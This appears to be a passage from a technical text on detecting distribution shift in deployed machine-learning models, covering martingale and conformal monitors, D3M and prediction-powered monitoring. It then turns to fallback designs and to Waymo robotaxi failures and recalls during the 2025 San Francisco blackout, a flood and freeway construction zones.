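If no bet is profitable, a gambler who starts with 1 has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, because a higher chance would let the gambler average more than 1 by stopping there. A developer who wants a lifetime false-alarm probability of at most 1% can therefore raise the alarm when the wealth reaches 100.

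In the example, ε is 5%, and a λ of 2.105 makes an error multiply the wealth by 3 and a correct answer multiply it by 0.895. These are the same ratios that CUSUM uses, before taking logarithms. Once the error rate has risen to 15%, the logarithm of the wealth grows on average by

0.15 × ln 3 + 0.85 × ln 0.895 ≈ 0.0703 per case.

The wealth therefore takes about ln 100 ÷ 0.0703, or 66, labelled cases on average to reach 100. This estimate assumes that the wealth lands exactly on 100, but the last error usually carries it past. Allowing for that, the average is between 66 and 81.

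The calculation also assumes that the betting starts when the error rate rises. If the gambler had already made the same bet on 1,000 cases at the normal rate, the wealth would typically have shrunk to about e⁻⁵¹, and recovering would raise the total delay to about 790 cases. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, avoid most of this loss by dividing the initial wealth among many gamblers, each of whom starts betting at a different case. Under their rule, the gambler who starts at case 1,001 gets only about 0.0000145 of the initial wealth but has lost none of it, and needs about 224 cases to turn it into 100.

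Liu and colleagues also prove that, with a lifetime limit on false alarms, a monitor's worst-case delay must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the time before the change, even if the exact kind of change is known in advance. CUSUM's delay does not grow this way, so a hospital that can tolerate an occasional false alarm may prefer CUSUM.

The betting martingale assumes very little about how the world changes, and it can monitor more than one setting of a system. Timans and colleagues run a separate martingale for each possible threshold of an outlier detector and rule out a threshold when its martingale's wealth reaches the limit. If no threshold is left, the model itself probably needs an update. But the bound on false alarms applies to each threshold separately, so it does not cover a developer who keeps switching to whichever threshold currently looks best.

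These delays are all measured in labelled cases, which can take a long time to collect. If a hospital confirms the outcomes of 20 patients a week, 66 cases take more than three weeks. If the model predicts death within 14 days, the hospital must also wait until those 14 days have passed to know that a patient has survived.

### When only the inputs are available

Many monitors look for changes in the inputs, which are available immediately. A two-sample test compares a batch of recent inputs with a batch from before deployment to check whether both could have come from the same distribution. One version trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, then tests it on examples it has not seen. If the distribution has not changed, the classifier should do no better than chance. On 100 old and 100 new examples, it should get about 100 right, with a standard deviation of 7, so 120 right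 would be good evidence of a shift.

Repeating such a test makes a false alarm more likely. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run once a week on fresh batches, has a 93% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year.

A conformal martingale avoids this by betting on one input at a time. It gives each input a score, such as the classifier's uncertainty, and calculates the rank r, the share of earlier scores that are no higher. This is essentially a conformal p-value. If nothing has changed, the average rank is ½, so multiplying the wealth by

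1 + η(r − ½)

is a fair bet, where η is the size and direction of the bet. With η = 1, a rank of 0.9 multiplies the wealth by 1.4, and a rank of 0.3 multiplies it by 0.8. If scores rise after a shift, ranks tend to be high and the wealth grows.

The standard version ranks each score among all the earlier ones, including those that arrived after the shift, so the evidence of a shift weakens as new scores accumulate. Suppose 1,000 ordinary scores are followed by a shift that makes every new score higher than all of them. The first new score has a rank of about 1. After 1,000 new scores, half of the comparison set is new, and the average rank of the next score falls to 0.75. After 9,000, it falls to 0.55, close to the 0.5 expected with no shift.

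Shaer and colleagues proposed a solution in 2026, which is to compare every new score with a fixed reference set collected before deployment. This creates a new difficulty. A finite reference set is never perfectly representative, so the average rank of ordinary inputs might be 0.51, and a gambler could slowly get rich on this small bias. Their method therefore charges a penalty for each bet:

1 + κ(η(r − ½) − |η|ε),

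where ε now stands for the possible error in the ranks, and κ is a constant that keeps the bets within a safe range. A standard bound puts ε at √(ln(2 ÷ δ) ÷ 2n) for n reference scores, where δ is the probability that the reference set is worse than the bound allows. With 1,000 scores and a δ of 5%, ε is about 0.043. A shift that moves the average rank from 0.50 to 0.54 is then too small to detect, however long the monitor runs. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α + (1 − α)δ, or just under 10% if α is also 5%.

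Liu and colleagues found that this method detects a shift more slowly after a long period without one. On simulated scores whose average rose by one standard deviation, its median delay was 24 cases if the shift came immediately and 216 if it came after 4,000 ordinary cases. They applied their idea of many gamblers here too. When heavily corrupted images followed 8,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs, the new method had a median delay of 51 images, compared with 245 for the older one.

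Both methods can miss a shift that doesn't change the average rank. If half of the new scores were lower than every reference score and the other half were higher, the average rank would still be ½, even though no new input resembled the old ones. More generally, they can only detect a shift that affects the chosen score.

### Harmful and harmless shifts

A shift in the inputs can be harmless. In the earlier clinic example, the program that predicts infection from exposure stays just as accurate when more patients have been exposed, even though any good two-sample test will detect the change. A vaccine, by contrast, lowers the program's accuracy without changing the inputs, so no test on the inputs can detect the drop.

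| | Inputs change | Inputs stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy drops** | A sepsis model meets patients with a new disease | A vaccine makes infection rarer |
| **Accuracy holds** | More of a clinic's patients have been exposed | Ordinary operation |

Finlayson and colleagues list many easily overlooked changes in medicine that can harm a model's performance. An update to a hospital's record system can unintentionally redefine a variable. The introduction of statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, made models of heart disease risk inaccurate. When insurers paid hospitals differently for sepsis than for other causes of death, doctors recorded sepsis more often, even if it had not become more common.

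One recommendation is for hospitals to combine statistical monitoring with staff reports. A committee can check for new scanners, software and treatments, while doctors and nurses report predictions that conflict with their judgement. This costs little and can reveal changes that don't show up in the model's inputs, but it depends on staff noticing a pattern and having an easy way to report it.

### Monitoring disagreement without labels

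Without labels, a monitor can look for signs that a shift affects the model's predictions. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) do this with D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring). They reason that if many models fit the training data about equally well but give different answers on new inputs, the training data did not determine those answers, so the deployed model is more likely to be wrong.

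1. Train a network whose last layer is Bayesian, which means that it represents a range of plausible outputs for each input. The deployed model uses their average.
2. Draw a batch of ordinary inputs that were not used in training. Sample many sets of predictions from the last layer, and for each set, calculate the share of inputs on which it disagrees with the deployed model. Record the highest share, then repeat with many other batches.
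3. In use, calculate the same number for each batch of new inputs. Raise an alarm if it is higher than in, say, 90% of the ordinary batches.

The monitor does not need the training data after deployment, which helps when privacy rules restrict access to patient records. The table shows how often D3M and three alternatives detected shifts known to reduce accuracy, with a target false-alarm rate of 10%. The heart disease data comes from different hospitals, CIFAR-10.1 is a new version of a standard set of small photographs, and Camelyon17 contains microscope images of lymph nodes from several hospitals.

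| Method | Heart disease, 10 inputs | Heart disease, 50 inputs | CIFAR-10.1, 10 inputs | CIFAR-10.1, 50 inputs | Camelyon17, 10 inputs | Camelyon17, 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier two-sample test | 15% | 98% | 3% | 4% | 11% | 59% |
| Deep-kernel two-sample test | 9% | 27% | 24% | 5% | 42% | 69% |
| Detectron | 24% | 82% | 37% | 83% | 97% | 96% |
| D3M | 38% | 69% | 40% | 74% | 89% | 99% |

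The classifier test did best on heart disease with 50 inputs but was useless on CIFAR-10.1, where the new photographs look very similar to the old ones. Detectron also measures disagreement and was about as good as D3M overall, but it needs the training data and has to fine-tune a network during monitoring. D3M's results varied a lot between runs. On heart disease, its detection rate fell from 38% with 10 inputs to 25% with 20, and the standard deviation at 50 inputs was 33 percentage points. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest larger batches.

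They also tested whether D3M ignores harmless shifts, using models that predict death within 14 days from hospital records. A model trained on patients from before 2018 lost little or no accuracy in later years, and D3M rarely raised an alarm. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the test data, accuracy clearly fell, and D3M and the other methods all detected it.

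These results are encouraging, but disagreement tracks accuracy only under certain assumptions about the change, which the vaccine would violate. The inputs would be the same as before, so the sampled models would disagree just as often, even though they were wrong more often. Disagreement also misses any error that all the sampled models share. D3M's false-alarm limit applies to each batch separately, so a hospital that checks one batch a week at the 10% level should expect about five false alarms a year.

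### Adding a few labels

A small number of true labels can remove the need for such assumptions. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine them with guesses from a second model. In its simplest form, their estimate is

error rate = A + (B − C),

where A is the error rate on unlabelled cases if the second model's guesses are taken as correct, B is the true error rate on labelled cases, and C is the error rate on those same labelled cases according to the guesses.

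Suppose the second model's guesses give an error rate of 8% on 1,000 unlabelled cases. On 100 labelled cases they give 9%, but the true rate is 12%. The guesses are 3 points too low, so the corrected estimate is 8 + 3 = 11%. The correction makes the estimate right on average even if the second model is bad. A good second model makes the estimate more precise than one from the labelled cases alone.

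The monitor calculates a lower confidence bound on the average error rate since deployment, and this bound holds at all times simultaneously. The monitor raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds an upper bound on the original error rate plus a tolerance that the developer chooses. The method needs at least one true label at every step and assumes that labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same distribution. A hospital that only confirmed the diagnoses of patients the model flagged would violate this assumption, because it would never find the cases that the model missed.

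The researchers tested the method with one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases per step. In one test, they gradually added noise to small photographs. In the other, from step 200 onwards, they gave harder questions to Qwen2-VL-2B, a small language model that can also read images.

| Time step | Noisy photographs | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate exceeds the limit | 600 | 280 |
| Alarm with labels and guesses | about 760 | about 500 |
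| Alarm with labels only | about 800 | about 530 |

Adding guesses shortened the delay before an alarm by about 20% on photographs and 12% on questions. A method that used no labels never raised an alarm on the photographs during the test. The delay also depended on the quality of the guesses. On the questions, the average alarm came at step 450 with guesses from GPT-4.1 and at step 509 with guesses from a much smaller model. The tests allowed a false-alarm probability of up to 25%, which is too high for many uses, and a stricter limit would lengthen the delays.

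Part of the delay comes from averaging over the whole period since deployment. Suppose a model has an error rate of 5% for its first 1,000 cases and 15% afterwards, and the developer tolerates up to 10%. The average only reaches 10% after another 1,000 cases, so even a monitor with access to the true error rates could not raise the alarm sooner. Zhang and colleagues chose this measure because they wanted to detect lasting deterioration, but a short period of serious errors may not push the average above the limit.

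### Testing a dynamics model's predictions

Robots and other systems that plan often use a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. The actual next state arrives moments later and serves as the label, so no human has to provide one. A car can therefore detect a flat tyre by comparing how it turns with the turn predicted from the steering angle, even though every input is ordinary.

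The game-playing framework HYDRA monitors its model with alarm thresholds that its designers choose for each game. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) instead provides a lifetime limit on false alarms. Its dynamics model gives a range for each probability, since estimates from limited data are never exact. The monitor bets on the next state, and a bet is allowed only if its average payoff is at most 1 for every set of probabilities within the ranges. The monitor raises an alarm at once if the next state is impossible under the model.

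In their example, a robot moves left or right along a line. The model expects each move to succeed with a probability between 65% and 85%. An unmodelled wind from the left then raises the success rate to 95% for moves to the right and lowers it to 55% for moves to the left. Suppose the robot always tries to move right, and the monitor's bet multiplies its wealth by 1.1 when the move succeeds and by 0.4 when it fails. The highest average payoff the model allows is

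0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995,

so the bet is fair. In the wind, the logarithm of the wealth grows by about 0.045 per step, and an alarm with a 5% lifetime limit takes about 67 steps.

In practice, the monitor has to learn which bets to make, and its speed depends on the information it uses. One experiment compared several monitors using a robot that tried to move left 90% of the time on a line of 13 cells. A monitor that knew about the wind would need about 130 steps on average.

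| What the monitor uses | Steps to an alarm |
|---|---|
| The robot's position and the model's prediction | about 350 |
| Only how probable the model considered each outcome | about 1,200 |
| A separate estimate for every position and action | about 2,100 |

The slowest monitor had to learn about the wind separately in each cell, although the wind was the same everywhere. The monitor that only considered how probable each outcome was had a more serious weakness. It cannot detect the wind if the robot tries to move left and right equally often, because the robot's moves then succeed 75% of the time on average, exactly as the model predicts.

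Kurečka and colleagues ran 925 tests in 23 environments and found that their monitor generally raised alarms sooner than existing ones. Adding informative features also greatly reduced the number of changes it missed. But someone has to choose those features, and the monitor gets no data about parts of the world the robot does not visit. The theory also assumes a finite number of states and actions, so a developer would have to simplify a real car's continuous motion before applying the theory.

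### Models that adapt themselves

Some systems keep learning after deployment, which can undermine their monitors. A conformal martingale's guarantee requires the scores to be exchangeable when nothing has changed, meaning that every order of the same scores is equally likely. *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies forecasting systems that use a fixed model's recent errors both to correct it and to monitor for signs of trouble.

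Each forecast covered the next 96 time steps, so two consecutive forecasts shared 95 of the 96 values they were predicting. One unusual value could therefore affect the scores of up to 96 forecasts in a row, and the monitor counted each score as separate evidence. A simulation isolated this effect by using data in which nothing changed and forecasts that were as good as possible. When every forecast had independent values, the monitor raised a false alarm in two or three of 60 runs, which is consistent with its 5% limit. When the values overlapped, it raised one in 58 or 59 of 60 runs. Using only every 96th forecast restored the 5% guarantee but left far fewer scores.

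Adaptation can itself cause false alarms. In another simulation with no real change, the system was still learning how noisy the data were, so its average score rose gradually from 90 to 96. The monitor flagged this as a shift in all 60 runs. When the researchers fixed the noise estimate, the monitor raised an alarm in only one run.

On five real data streams, including electricity use and traffic, the monitor raised alarms in every run, even without artificial disturbance. Some of these alarms may have been correct, since real data change. But in a related comparison, using only every 96th score cut the proportion of runs with an alarm from about 65% to 4%, so overlap between scores probably caused most of the alarms on the real streams. The errors of the fixed models also triggered alarms, so a system can have this problem without adapting. A hospital that scored the same patients every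 hour could easily have it too.

Adaptation can also hide real changes. When a lasting change occurred, the adaptive system adjusted within 96 steps and its errors returned to normal, while the fixed model's errors stayed high. A developer should therefore keep a fixed copy of the original model running and monitor its errors as well. Comparing the two also helps show whether adaptation improves accuracy. In 29 of 30 comparisons under realistic conditions, the adapted forecasts were less accurate than the original model's.

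### Choosing a monitor

The choice depends mainly on what the developer can observe. In the table, a "lifetime limit" is a limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm.

| What is observed | Method | Guarantee | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| True outcomes | CUSUM | Minimum average time before a false alarm | Harm done before the outcomes arrive |
| True outcomes | Betting martingale | Lifetime limit | The same, with longer delays after a quiet period |
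| Batches of inputs | Two-sample test | False-alarm rate per test | Changed mechanisms; cannot tell harmful shifts from harmless ones |
| Single inputs | Conformal martingale with a fixed reference | Lifetime limit, if the scores are independent | The same, and shifts that leave the average rank unchanged |
| Inputs and the model's predictions | D3M | False-alarm rate per batch; detection under assumptions about the shift | Changed mechanisms, and errors on which the sampled models agree |
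| Inputs and a few true outcomes | Prediction-powered monitoring | Lifetime limit, if the labelled cases are representative | Short periods of serious errors |
| States and actions | Betting against a dynamics model | Lifetime limit, if the model's ranges are right | Changes in places the system does not visit, or that the chosen features do not reveal |

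## What to do when an alarm sounds

An alarm prevents harm only if the system then does something safer than carrying on. It can abstain, ask a person, hand control to a simpler program, stop, or stay out of conditions it handles badly. Each response can make things worse, as happened several times with Waymo's robotaxis between December 2025 and November 2026.

| Response | Safe when | Dangerous when |
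|---|---|---|
| Abstain | The case can wait and someone else will deal with it | People take silence to mean that nothing is wrong |
| Ask a person | The answer comes before the situation changes | Many systems ask at once |
| Switch to a simple controller | The switch comes while that controller can still cope | The simple controller's own assumptions are false |
| Stop | Standing still harms nobody | The system blocks a road or leaves a task half done |
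| Narrow the operating domain | The system can recognise the boundary in advance | Events push the system across the boundary |

### Abstaining and asking

Abstaining suits the insect classifier well. In the earlier example, a detector flagged 190 of the 200 foreign objects in a sample of 1,000, along with 40 of the 800 insects. The classifier labels the remaining 770 objects, so its coverage (the share of cases it answers) is 77%. If it mislabels 10% of the insects, its error rate on the cases it answers is about 11%, compared with 28% if it had labelled everything. The specimens can wait for an expert, who can sort the 230 rejected objects in under eight hours at two minutes each.

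A hospital patient cannot wait long. If a sepsis model abstains by sending no alert, nurses may assume the patient is fine. Nurses therefore need a notice that the model has made no prediction, and somebody has to examine the patient instead.

Asking a person also takes time. A car travelling at 18 metres per second (40 mph) covers 180 metres in the ten seconds a remote worker might need to look at a picture and reply. A car that asks for help therefore needs something safe to do while it waits.

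### A simple controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, provides such a fallback. A complex controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the system. A simple controller performs worse, but engineers can prove that it will keep the system safe if it takes over while the system is in a known set of states. A decision module checks the state at short intervals and switches to the simple controller before the system can leave that set.

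Suppose the simple controller only brakes, slowing the car by 5 metres per second every second. From 18 metres per second, the car needs 18² ÷ (2 × 5), or 32.4 metres, to stop. If the module checks ten times a second, the car covers another 1.8 metres between checks, so the module must switch as soon as the gap to an obstacle drops below 34.2 metres.

Simplex is unusually useful against causes of failure that nobody has modelled, because it works without anyone having to understand the complex controller. The controller may behave badly because of a novel object, a software bug or a poor training set, and the module intervenes at the same distance in each case.

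The proof still depends on a model, though a smaller one. On ice, where the brakes might slow the car by only 1 metre per second every second, the car needs 162 metres to brake to a halt, so switching at 34.2 metres is far too late. The module also has to detect the obstacle. If it uses the same camera and network as the complex controller, both can miss the same pedestrian. Stopping is also a good fallback only where a stationary car is safe.

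### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a blackout hit about a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and the company's account of the day, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, says they passed through more than 7,000 dark signals. But the cars sometimes sent requests to remote workers to confirm their choice first. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time, the requests piled up, answers came late, and waiting cars added to the congestion.

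Waymo had planned for dark traffic signals but had not modelled a large number of cars sending queries about them at once. The following invented numbers illustrate how such a surge can overwhelm a system that normally has plenty of spare capacity.

Suppose a fleet of 800 cars has 40 remote workers who each need a minute per question, so together they can answer 40 a minute. On an ordinary day, each car sends a question once every two hours, and the fleet sends about seven a minute. If the cars send questions independently, the standard deviation is about 2.6, so a minute with more than 40 questions practically never occurs. But in a blackout, every moving car sends six questions an hour, and 80 arrive in the first minute.

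At first, the queue grows by 40 cars a minute. It then slows down, because a car that is waiting for an answer does not ask anything else. If W cars are waiting, the others ask 6 × (800 − W) questions an hour, and the queue stops growing when

6 × (800 − W) = 2,400,

which gives W = 400. Half of the fleet is then stationary at any moment, and each car waits 400 ÷ 2,400 of an hour, or ten minutes, for its answer. About 250 cars are already waiting ten minutes after the lights go out.

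| Cars | Questions per moving car per hour | Answers available per hour | Cars waiting | Time to an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.5 | 2,400 | about 7 | 1 minute |
| 800 | 6 | 2,400 | 400 | 10 minutes |
| 1,600 | 6 | 2,400 | 1,200 | 30 minutes |
| 800 | 6 | 3,600 | 200 | 3 minutes |
| 800 | 2 | 2,400 | about 26 | 1 minute |

Doubling the fleet without hiring staff leaves all 800 extra cars stuck in the queue, because staff can answer only 2,400 questions an hour, enough to keep 400 cars moving. With the original fleet, hiring 50% more staff still leaves 200 cars stuck. Reducing the number of questions works much better. Waymo did this when it began sending cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". The drawback is that the cars rely more on their own judgement, which the checks existed to protect against. A developer could also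 set a time limit, after which a car with no answer parks at the kerb.

Waymo had fewer staff per vehicle than in the example. It told city supervisors that about 70 people at a time assist its whole fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* put the fleet at more than 2,500 vehicles, or about 36 vehicles per person. In the same article, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, called for rules requiring backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. Koopman said regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake.

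Accounts differ on what went wrong. CBS News reported that the cars lost contact with their base when the mobile network failed, but it also quoted Waymo's explanation that requests had overwhelmed the system. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, written soon after the blackout, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith considered several possible causes, including a lost connection, a poor system for sorting requests, and cars rejecting every suggestion the staff could make. The cause matters because extra staff cannot help a car that cannot reach them. Outsiders cannot easily determine it. A lawyer for Waymo refused to tell a state hearing how many cars had stalled and called the number a trade secret, according to SFist's *Waymo Safety Concerns During Emergencies Being Discussed In SF Hearing* (2026).

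### When stopping is unsafe

The city received reports of 63 cases of Waymo cars stopped in intersections. Compared with 7,000 successful crossings, this is less than 1%, if the reports are complete. But one stopped car in an intersection can block hundreds of others. A city supervisor said that stalled robotaxis had obstructed emergency vehicles on their way to the substation where a fire had helped cause the blackout. According to Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*, the head of the city's emergency department testified that police had to help move cars at four or more intersections, and that one staff member spent nearly an hour on hold with Waymo. Waymo accepted responsibility for the communication failures and said it did not want emergency workers to routinely move its cars.

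When a self-driving car cannot continue, it should reach a state that engineers call a "minimal risk condition". Smith wants the standard that defines this term to set a minimum level of safety for it. He argues that a car that simply pauses in a traffic lane, where a human driver would not, still depends on a person to take over. He concludes that it should not count as level 4, the category for cars that can reach a safe state without human help.

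Smith also noticed robotaxis blocking one another, and suggests that remote staff may have to free particular cars first. This is hard if the company's software treats each car as independent. Waymo eventually treated the fleet as a single system by pausing its service, telling the cars to pull over and park, and bringing them back to their depots in waves. It resumed service a day later.

The same problem occurred on a smaller scale in 2024. One Waymo car pulled over behind some traffic cones, out of the way of traffic. The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024) reported that five more robotaxis and several human drivers then followed it into the closed road. The first car's only other route led onto a freeway, where Waymo required a human driver at the time. That restriction made the car safer in general, but here it left the car with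 no route it was allowed to take.

San Francisco still had complaints after Waymo made changes following the blackout. The company's cars contributed to gridlock during the 2026 Fourth of July celebrations, and the mayor asked California for new standards for major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

### Detecting a flood and driving into it

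On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. It detected water that was possibly too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The water swept the car away, as Engadget reported in *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*.

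Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. This recall is a formal notice of a defect, and the cars can stay in service. US law requires the notice even if the company has already corrected its software, as NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* explains.

The detector had worked, but the response was too weak. Slowing down is sensible for a puddle. It also gives the car time to examine deeper water, but this only helps if the car will stop when the water still looks deep. If driving into a flood is 1,000 times as bad as taking a detour, the car should take the detour whenever the chance that the water is too deep exceeds about 0.1%. Slowing down barely changes this threshold if most of the damage comes from entering the water at all.

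Waymo first narrowed the operating domain. On the day of the incident, it used weather data and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. Waymo could do this quickly because it did not need a new way to judge water depth. But the restriction depends on predicting where floods will occur. In May, Waymo had to pause service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

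When NHTSA acknowledged the recall, it told Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy. In November, several Waymo cars stalled on flooded streets in San Francisco, where the water was up to three feet deep, according to Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026). The recall concerned faster roads, so the stalls may have been due to a separate weakness.

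### Closed lanes and hand signals

Waymo had more trouble with freeway construction zones, because its first repairs did not last. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

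Better novelty detection could have helped only when a car failed to recognise a construction zone. A car that recognises the zone but enters it to avoid something else needs to rank dangers differently. Waymo's update addressed both causes and also made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. The company recalled 3,871 vehicles and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) reports eleven more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction zone near Burlingame. The next day, another car tried to pass highway police who were running a traffic break, in which police cars with flashing lights weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). Written road rules barely cover traffic breaks,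 but most drivers who have never seen one will slow down and stay behind the police.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department said the new incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and the repairs made after May. The ban will last until Waymo shows that its corrections work. Waymo also suspended freeway trips in other states.

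On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy. The other followed a collision on 8 May at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which summarises the filing, the car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved forward into another vehicle. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, gives the same outline and adds that Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, almost six months after the crash.

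This car had recognized the officer's signal, but it apparently lacked a variable for an instruction that still applies after the person who gave it is out of view. Hogan expects the company to solve such problems one recall at a time. If there are many rare kinds of problem, as in Koopman's example of 100,000 kinds of surprise, that could take a very long time.

Waymo described the November recalls as "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach", in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. It said that none of the closed-lane incidents had led to a collision or injury. In June 2026, the company claimed 92% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers, and it later raised its claim for serious crashes to 95%. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* reports that Waymo's data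 covered 170 million miles at the time of the flood recall.

Waymo made these comparisons itself, but there is some outside support for the trend. An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, although its accidents in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as the fleet grew. A fleet can have a low average crash rate and still behave poorly in unusual conditions, because blackouts and police traffic breaks make up a tiny share of all miles, and an ambulance stuck behind a robotaxi does not count as a crash.

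### Diagnosis and repair

A fallback limits the damage, but the developer still has to find out what happened and change the system. In his 2024 talk, Dietterich distinguishes easy repairs from harder ones. If the cause is a novel class, the developer can collect examples and retrain the classifier. If the controller made a mistake in a situation the model can represent, the developer can generate more training runs of it, for instance in a simulator like Waymo's.

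Repairs are harder when something hides an object in a way the system has not encountered. Dietterich suggests improving the uncertainty estimates, so that the controller becomes more cautious when its view is poor, or adding a sensor that can see past the obstruction. A novel hazard is harder still, because the developer must work out when it occurs, mark those conditions as dangerous and retrain the controller. This may require new variables and sensors, which agents that repair their own models cannot add. For example, a car needs to estimate the depth of floodwater, but a camera sees only the surface.

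A change to one part of a system can also cause a fault in another. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. An older feature made its cars move on if they were blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a stopped school bus was blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) dates the first known case to 22 September. Waymo found the cause in October and finished updating the cars on 17 November.

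The filing describes a clear diagnosis and a specific repair, but the violations continued. In November 2026, the regulator began investigating whether the update had worked. Most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place, according to The Straits Times. A developer should monitor a repaired system for the original failure as well as new ones, because the first explanation may not cover every case.

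### Near misses

Collisions are rare, so a developer who waits for them will learn slowly. Near misses provide more data. A car can easily record some of them, such as each time it comes closer to a cyclist than its safety margin allows, but this record doesn't show others. Dietterich imagines a car that must stay at least 2 metres from pedestrians. A pedestrian sees it coming and jumps clear, so the car records that it kept its distance. He calls this a counterfactual near miss, because the car would have broken the rule if the pedestrian had not reacted.

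A developer can detect such cases with the kind of intervention described in the section on causal structure. The developer simulates the recorded situation with the pedestrian standing still instead of jumping, and checks what the car would have done.

Suppose the car is travelling at 10 metres per second and the pedestrian jumps out of the way when the car is 15 metres away. The brakes slow the car by 5 metres per second every second, so it needs 10 metres to stop. A controller that brakes at 12 metres would have stopped the car 2 metres short of the pedestrian and kept to the rule. One that waits until 8 metres would have hit the pedestrian at √(10² − 2 × 5 × 8), or about 4.5 metres per second. Both controllers would leave the same record, because the pedestrian left the road before either would have braked.

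The result depends on what the simulated pedestrian does. People constantly make small adjustments to avoid one another, and a simulation in which nobody moved aside would produce far too many near misses. Dietterich lists counterfactual hazards as a subject for future research.

The idea still changes how one should read reports of incidents without injuries. The robotaxi on the San Francisco freeway avoided a collision partly because police held it back. A car that passes a stopped school bus when no child is crossing makes the same mistake as one that does so and hits a child.

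### High-reliability organisations

Some organisations run dangerous operations for years with very few accidents. Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts studied how they do it, and Dietterich recommends five of these organisations' habits to people who build and operate AI.

The first is a preoccupation with failure. Members believe that the system has faults nobody has found yet, and treat every anomaly and near miss as a symptom of one. Waymo did this to some extent in May 2026, when its safety committee met and suspended freeway driving the day after seven cars had entered closed lanes. These organisations are also reluctant to accept simple explanations. After the Phoenix incidents in April, Waymo concentrated on recognising closures, but it later gave the ranking of hazards as one possible cause of the May incidents.

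Sensitivity to operations means knowing at all times what is happening in the field. A company lacks this if it leaves a city's emergency department on hold for nearly an hour during a blackout. Commitment to resilience means being able to contain errors and recover from them, and practising improvised solutions beforehand. Finally, these organisations defer to expertise, so in a crisis authority passes to whoever can solve the problem, regardless of rank. In San Francisco, by contrast, officials got through to Waymo only after the mayor phoned personally.

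Researchers identified these habits by studying organisations that already had good safety records, so it is hard to say how much the habits contribute to safety. But adopting them is a small burden compared with an accident, and it does not require anyone to predict what will go wrong. Dietterich adds that developers should keep the whole design process "on standby" so they can quickly reconsider earlier choices when the world changes. This means keeping the training data, the tests and people who understand them available after release. He also warns that budget cuts and staff reductions tend to push systems towards the limits of safe operation, and that only people currently detect and correct this.

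### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after sale. Providers must follow a written plan for collecting and analysing performance data throughout a system's life. They must also report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning about them.

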